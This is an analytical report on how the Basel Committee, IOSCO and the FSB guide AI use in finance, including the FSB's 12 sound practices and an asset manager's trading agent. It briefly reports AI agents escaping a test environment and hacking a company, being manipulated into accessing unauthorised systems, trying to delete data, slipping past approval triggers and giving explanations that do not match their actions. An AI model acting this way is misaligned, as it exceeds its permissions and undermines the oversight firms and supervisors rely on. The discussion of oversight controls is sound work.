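The Basel Committee's 2024 report on the digitalisation of finance built on sound practices from 2018. It covered AI, cloud computing, distributed ledgers and the software interfaces that connect banks with other companies, according to Finextra's *Basel Committee publishes report on the digitalisation of finance*. Pablo Hernández de Cos, then the Committee's chair, said banks should anticipate AI risks as part of their day-to-day governance. He thought it was still unclear whether AI in banking would be good or bad for global financial stability, Reuters' *Banks told to anticipate risks from using AI, machine learning* reported.

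The Basel Committee (2025) discussed banks' recent uses of AI and trends in digital fraud at its November 2025 meeting. It also approved principles for managing third-party risk. The principles are not specific to AI, but they matter for a bank that rents its model from a technology company, because the bank must manage its suppliers whatever product they provide.

The Basel Committee (2026) published a report in June on technology failures that can interrupt a bank's critical services without any attack. The report describes existing practices, which banks and supervisors can adapt to their circumstances. In May, the Committee had discussed the cyber threat from frontier models, but the only next steps it announced were to monitor developments and exchange experience.

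In September the Committee came closer to changing a standard. Members meeting in Indonesia discussed banks' growing dependence on shared technology and the possibility that AI would expose many banks to the same risks. They decided to review whether the current categories of operational-risk losses were adequate, with particular attention to cybersecurity and AI, according to Teixeira Alves (2026) in *Comité de Basileia reforça vigilância sobre inteligência artificial e risco das criptomoedas*.

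This could give supervisors data that they lack. The Basel framework sorts operational losses into seven types, including external fraud, system failures and improper dealings with clients, but none is specific to AI. If criminals tricked AI agents at two banks into releasing €2 million each, one bank might record the loss as external fraud and the other as a payment processing failure. Neither entry would show that AI was involved, so a supervisor could not add up such losses across banks. Past losses can also affect how much capital a large bank must hold, which gives banks a reason to care about the categories.

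The Committee has since taken an interest in loans and investments too. In November it discussed data-centre financing and banks' AI-related exposures, according to AiSeek's *Basel Committee Agrees to Targeted Consultation on Liquidity Principles* (2026), which summarises notices from two Japanese authorities. Ordinary credit rules already apply to loans for data centres, so the Committee can examine this risk without first deciding how banks should use AI.

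### Bank soundness and investor protection

The Basel Committee and IOSCO can view the same mistake differently, depending on who bears the loss. When an investment adviser's AI system recommends unsuitable funds, the clients bear the loss, so IOSCO's members have to care about it even if the adviser is financially healthy. A bank supervisor would worry mainly if the bank that owned the adviser faced large compensation claims. The conduct problem would then also be an operational loss for the bank, and both supervisors would have an interest in it.

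Some mistakes fall largely outside both remits. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses loans to 500 reliable borrowers because of an error in its model. The lost interest doesn't threaten the bank's soundness, and no investor or securities market is involved. The applicants mostly rely on national consumer credit and discrimination laws. Among the international bodies, the OECD has done the most relevant work, since it developed the G20's principles on financial consumer protection.

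### What transparency requires in two cases

All of these bodies can endorse a general principle such as transparency. Under the OECD's version, people should know when they are dealing with AI, and those it harms should have enough information to challenge the result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use the related term *explainability* for how far someone can explain a model's output to a human, though a bank supervisor and an investor need different explanations.

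A bank lends €10,000 to each of 10,000 people. Its AI model predicts that 2 percent will default, and the bank expects to recover half of each defaulted loan. Its expected loss is 200 defaults times €5,000, or €1 million. If 4 percent default, the loss doubles to €2 million. The supervisor wants to know whether the model could be that wrong and under what conditions, so it will ask what data the developers used, how the model performed in past downturns and who approved it. It would learn little about the total loss from the reasons for refusing one applicant, though those reasons matter a great deal to the applicant.

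Even those individual reasons may be unreliable. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* lists weaknesses that the Institute's paper found in current techniques. An explanation may not match how the model reached its decision, and a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation. For example, the bank might tell one applicant that she has too much debt and another, who earns €50 more a month, that his employment history is too short. There may be no correct answer to check either explanation against.

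For this reason Pérez-Cruz and colleagues were willing to accept some loss of explainability in return for better performance, as long as firms manage the risks. They suggested tighter limits on models that help determine a bank's capital. Supervisors could restrict complex models to certain types of loan or apply an output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. A floor lets the supervisor limit the damage from a bad model without understanding every output. Under Basel III, the Committee's main set of bank standards, the floor is 72.5 percent. If the standard method gives a bank €100 million of risk-weighted assets and its models give €60 million, the bank must use €72.5 million.

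That solution would not help the client of an investment adviser. Suppose an AI system recommends a fund that charges 1.5 percent a year when a similar one charges 0.3 percent. On an investment of €50,000, the client pays an extra €600 in the first year. She needs to know that software made the recommendation, what information about her it used, what the fund costs and whether the adviser earns more if she buys it. The system might be following an instruction to prefer the adviser's own funds. An engineer could explain that output perfectly, but the client would still be misled if nobody told her about the conflict of interest.

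A securities regulator would therefore check what the adviser disclosed and whether the fund suited the client, as well as how the model worked. A financial group that both lends and gives advice could keep one inventory of its AI systems and one set of test records for its supervisors. It would still have to explain how the credit model affects the bank's possible losses and how the recommendation serves the client's interests.

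## Guidance for firms and supervisors, and where it overlaps

IOSCO and the FSB both published guidance on AI in 2026. IOSCO's toolkit is for supervisors and the FSB's sound practices are for firms, but the questions supervisors ask and the controls firms use often concern the same things, such as who approved a model or what happens if its supplier fails.

### IOSCO's six measures and its toolkit

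Much of the common ground dates from September 2021, when IOSCO issued guidance on the use of AI and machine learning by asset managers and by market intermediaries such as brokers. It consisted of six measures addressed to regulators, who were to consider requiring firms to:

- make designated senior managers responsible for AI;
- test models before using them and monitor them afterwards;
- have staff with the skills to run the models and challenge their results;
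- understand how much they rely on outside suppliers, and oversee them;
- give clients meaningful information about AI that affects their outcomes;
- check that the data behind a model is good enough, and broad enough, to prevent bias.

These measures were not binding and set out what a regulator might ask of a firm. The 2026 toolkit deals more with how to check whether the firm is doing it.

Citibank's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 6 2026* (2026) summarises the toolkit's three layers. The first sets out risk areas that may deserve a supervisor's attention. The second provides tools for overseeing four areas: governance and risk management, third parties and outsourcing, disclosure, and recordkeeping and reporting. The third offers indicators of AI adoption and use, and ways to get the information from firms.

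A supervisor could use the layers in that order. XBRL's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026) lists the growing opacity of AI models among the concerns behind the toolkit. To address this, for example, a supervisor might ask one broker what records it keeps and who understands its trading model, then use the indicators to find out how many other brokers run similar models. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the tools apply throughout a system's life and to every type of AI, from older machine learning to agents.

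The third layer addresses a problem the FSB examined seven months earlier in its report on monitoring AI adoption. Securities regulators can now consult guidance from both bodies on what to measure. The overlap could help if it leads them to collect the same figures as bank supervisors, but it could be a nuisance if each authority picks different indicators from the two texts.

### The FSB's 12 practices

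The FSB published the final version of its sound practices on 15 October 2026. The first four cover the whole organisation and the other eight cover the life of an AI system, as DIGIT sets out.

| | Practice | What the FSB asks of a firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strategic direction and oversight | Make sure AI fits the business strategy and the risk the firm is willing to take |
| 2 | Governance and accountability | Decide who is responsible for AI and its risks |
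| 3 | AI risk management | Add AI to existing risk management, and keep records of where the firm uses it |
| 4 | Organisational adaptability | Update skills and controls as the technology changes |
| 5 | Risk assessment | Assess each application before and during use |
| 6 | Technology selection | Choose a model that suits the task and its risks |
| 7 | Data governance | Keep data accurate, complete and secure |
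| 8 | Explainability and transparency | Understand how a system produces its results, or add controls where that is difficult |
| 9 | Performance management | Test and monitor systems regularly |
| 10 | Human oversight | Match supervision to the system's risk, complexity and autonomy |
| 11 | Cyber and ICT security | Prepare for attacks that exploit or target AI |
| 12 | Third-party risk management | Manage suppliers, including concentration and continuity of service |

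Five of IOSCO's six measures from 2021 have a fairly close counterpart in this list. The list has no separate practice for the sixth, telling clients about AI. The FSB's additions include cybersecurity and the choice of technology.

The FSB's guidance also covers far more firms than IOSCO's. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) describes the FSB's June draft as applying to all types of financial institution, whereas IOSCO's toolkit is for firms that securities regulators oversee. Both cover asset managers, but an insurer or a bank's mortgage department may find the FSB's practices useful and have no reason to read IOSCO's toolkit.

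Neither text was a direct response to the most capable models. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* reports that the FSB's consultation came amid concern about cybersecurity, partly caused by Anthropic's Mythos. But according to Orrick (2026), the FSB stated that it had not developed the practices to address the risks of frontier models, though some of them would help firms respond. A firm that follows all 12 practices could still be badly unprepared for an attacker using such a model.

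### What changed between June and October

The FSB's June draft already proposed limits on what agents could do and human approval for risky actions, such as financial transactions above a set size, Reuters reported at the time. The draft also suggested that firms could adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees".

The final version is firmer than the draft on agents. It calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB attributed the change to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks and controls involved. Policymakers had also become more worried about AI systems getting around safeguards after a series of incidents,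 including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The FSB removed the advice on "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change seems right. Giving an agent a supervisor and limited access to systems is sensible, but comparing it with staff could encourage managers to rely on common sense that the agent lacks. If a human trader is told to "sell this holding by the close" and the price halves at noon, the trader will probably call someone, whereas an agent may keep selling.

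In one FSB case study, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files, DIGIT reported. The revisions also added material on documentation, transparency and third-party risks.

### An asset manager's AI agent

Suppose an asset manager runs a share fund for retail investors. Its portfolio managers choose the shares, and an AI agent decides when to trade, how to split each trade into smaller orders and which broker to use. The agent runs on a model that the firm rents from a technology company. The table shows how the two texts would apply.

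| Issue | FSB practices, for the firm | IOSCO toolkit, for its supervisor | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Decide whether the agent fits the firm's strategy and who is responsible for it | Examine the firm's governance and risk management | Shared |
| Suppliers | Manage the model supplier and prepare for an interruption | Examine outsourcing, and monitor dependency on AI suppliers | Shared, with a wider view in IOSCO's text |
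| Human oversight | Set triggers for human approval | No separate area, though governance tools can cover it | More specific in the FSB's text |
| Disclosure | No separate practice on informing clients | Examine what the firm discloses | More specific in IOSCO's text |
| Records | Document risks and uses of AI | Examine recordkeeping and reporting | Shared |
| Compensation for a bad order | No binding rule | No binding rule | Neither settles it |

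The firm could meet most of the shared requests with one set of documents. For instance, its inventory of AI systems would help its board keep track of the agent and give an inspector a place to start. Skadden recommended such a central inventory when it reviewed the FSB's draft.

The speed of trading makes human oversight harder. If the agent sends 400 orders a day and a trader needs two minutes to check each one, the checks take more than 13 hours, so one trader can't approve them all. If the firm requires approval only for orders above €500,000, and 20 orders a day exceed that limit, the checks take 40 minutes.

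But the agent could avoid that trigger unintentionally. If told to sell €2 million of one company's shares with as little effect on the price as possible, it might place ten orders of €200,000. This is a normal way to trade, and no order would reach the limit. The firm would need a second trigger based on the total value of orders in one company's shares over the day. It might also want one for unusual conditions, such as a sharp fall in the price. The FSB's request for risk-based triggers suggests this approach, but the firm has to work out the triggers itself.

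The FSB's draft acknowledged that people cannot watch everything an agent does. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the draft identified six models of oversight. In the most hands-on, a person approves every output before the firm uses it. In one case study, a bank took this approach with an agent that proposed rules for detecting card fraud. The system helped develop or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and helped cut fraud losses by more than 20 percent in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period of 2025.

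The bank's method would not transfer easily to the asset manager, because a new fraud rule can usually wait until an analyst has read it, while an order may lose its value within minutes. The FSB also noted that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them, so a firm may need another AI agent to help monitor the first. That could work well if the second agent catches mistakes the first one misses, but if both run on the same rented model, they may miss the same mistakes, and the firm's check would be weaker than it appears.

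The supplier creates a similar difficulty. The asset manager can arrange to switch to another company's model if its usual one fails, and it can test the switch every few months. But if 30 asset managers have chosen the same backup, they may all need it on the same morning, and the second supplier may not have enough capacity. A firm can't discover this by testing only its own switch. IOSCO's toolkit helps supervisors monitor dependency on AI suppliers, as A&O Shearman notes, so it could help them notice when many firms share a backup, though they would still need some way to act on what they found.

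The fund's investors probably need to know less about an agent that only times orders than about one that picks the shares. A reasonable test for disclosure, from IOSCO's 2021 measure, is whether the AI affects client outcomes. Even an agent that only handles trading can affect them if it regularly gets worse prices or uses a broker that charges more. The FSB's practice on explainability would help the firm understand why this happens, but the firm would still have to decide what to tell investors, which is more clearly a matter for securities regulators.

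Records matter most after something has gone wrong. The agent might sell a holding after reading a false news story, but mention only a falling price in its written explanation. Because the explanation may not match what happened, the firm needs a log of the documents the agent opened and the orders it sent. MSP Advisory made this point in its response to the FSB's draft, asking the FSB to treat a model's account of its own reasoning as "unverified self-report", useful in an investigation but insufficient as proof.

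Finally, suppose the agent buys €3 million of the wrong company's shares and the shares fall 3 percent before staff can sell them. Contracts and national law determine whether the manager, the technology company or the fund's investors bear the €90,000 loss. IOSCO and the FSB cannot change those contracts or laws with voluntary guidance.

### Duplication and fragmentation

The case suggests that firms subject to both texts will face some duplication but no direct conflict. The amount of extra work depends largely on how national authorities use the texts. It will be small if a securities regulator and a bank supervisor accept the same inventory and test results. But if they ask for similar information under different headings, a financial group may have to describe the same agent several times, and in several countries.

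Industry groups had good reason to raise this before the FSB finished its text. The FSB's (2026) list of respondents to the consultation includes associations of banks in Germany, Spain and the US, and an association of savings and investment firms in South Africa. GFMA also responded, and welcomed the consultation and the FSB's leadership on the subject.

According to Orrick, the FSB says the practices build on existing and continuing work by itself and the standard-setting bodies, and do not establish an international standard. Skadden supports the first point, describing the practices as a consolidation of what major financial regulators already expect. The second point is less reassuring, because two non-binding texts can still lead to two questionnaires, which a firm can rarely ignore.

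Another concern is that the FSB might repeat guidance for banks while giving other firms less help than they need. The FSB (2026) seems aware of this risk, as it asked respondents in June for additional case studies, "particularly for nonbanks". Examples from asset managers would be especially valuable because these firms already know the general practices but lack evidence on how a particular trigger or backup works in a live market.

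Guidance for individual firms can also do little about concentration, since all of them may depend on the same few suppliers even if each is very well managed. IOSCO's toolkit gives supervisors a way to look across firms, which the FSB's practices cannot do. The two texts overlap on the contract between a firm and its supplier, and complement each other on the market as a whole.

### The case for firmer guidance

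Other respondents thought the draft required too little or was too vague to check. Stephen T, an independent respondent, approved of the 12 practices and of proportionality but proposed five additions for agents, each meant to turn an aspiration into a control that someone could examine. One was tested deactivation. The FSB had acknowledged that overriding an agent or repairing what it had done "can be difficult or impossible", so Stephen T wanted the final text to address this explicitly for important or high-risk agents. For the asset manager, tested deactivation would mean proving in advance that staff can stop the agent and deal with any orders it has already sent.

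MSP Advisory similarly wanted the documentation for the most important uses to be good enough for a third party to examine. Design Pty Ltd's *Response to Consultation* pointed out that the draft relied on human approval without explaining how a firm creates an approval, keeps evidence of it and verifies it later. This matters because the same draft warned about criminals convincingly impersonating authorised staff. For example, a criminal could use a fake voice on the phone to release a €5 million order that a trigger had paused.

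In its *Response to Consultation*, Finspector thought the FSB could say more about market conduct and consumer protection. Another respondent, Foveal Risk Advisory, criticised the practice on human oversight for treating an agent's actions entirely as a matter of internal control. It wanted the FSB to add a separate risk category for a firm's liability to outsiders, for example when an agent's unauthorised action affects a consumer's payment rights. Both changes would take the FSB further into conduct, where IOSCO and national consumer authorities do most of their work. Adopting them in full might make the FSB's text more complete but increase the overlap with those bodies.

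Large firms tend to want more discretion. JPMorgan Chase agreed that firms should be able to trace what an agent does, which it said may include the agent's use of memory and tools and the authorisation for its decisions. But it thought the level of detail should depend on the firm's own assessment of the risks. MSP Advisory's test would give more weight to what an outsider can verify. The difference would matter most when a firm has underestimated a risk, because the firm would then also have kept too few records for anyone else to find the mistake.

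Leaving firms room to judge has some merit. Detailed advice on AI can age quickly, and the FSB withdrew its suggestion about "synthetic employees" after four months. A small firm that uses AI to summarise research shouldn't need the same records as one that uses an AI agent to trade. Still, the critics' best proposals are compatible with both points. A test of whether staff can stop an agent does not depend on a particular technology, and the FSB could limit it to high-risk uses. It would also give supervisors a clear question to ask, even if the text remained voluntary.

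The October revisions partly addressed the critics' concerns by strengthening the advice on agents and adding material on documentation. According to DIGIT, the FSB has also promised to update the practices as AI and its uses develop, so it could still add firmer controls.

### IOSCO's review of industry practices

When IOSCO published its toolkit in May 2026, it also began a review of how firms are managing AI in capital markets, starting with a survey open to all stakeholders until 26 June. It covers governance, disclosure, and recordkeeping and reporting, according to the Central Bank of Ireland. Those are three of the toolkit's four areas of supervisory tools. It does not cover the fourth, third parties and outsourcing, where the FSB and the Basel Committee have both been active.

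With the review, IOSCO and the FSB are now both collecting examples of what firms do, which will probably widen their overlap on governance. A second set of examples about boards and lines of responsibility would add little unless it covered problems specific to markets, such as who may stop a trading agent when prices fall suddenly.

IOSCO has more room to add something new on disclosure and records. It could compare what asset managers tell investors about AI, or show which logs allowed a firm to reconstruct a bad trade. These findings would help securities regulators use the toolkit and give the FSB some of the non-bank examples it asked for.
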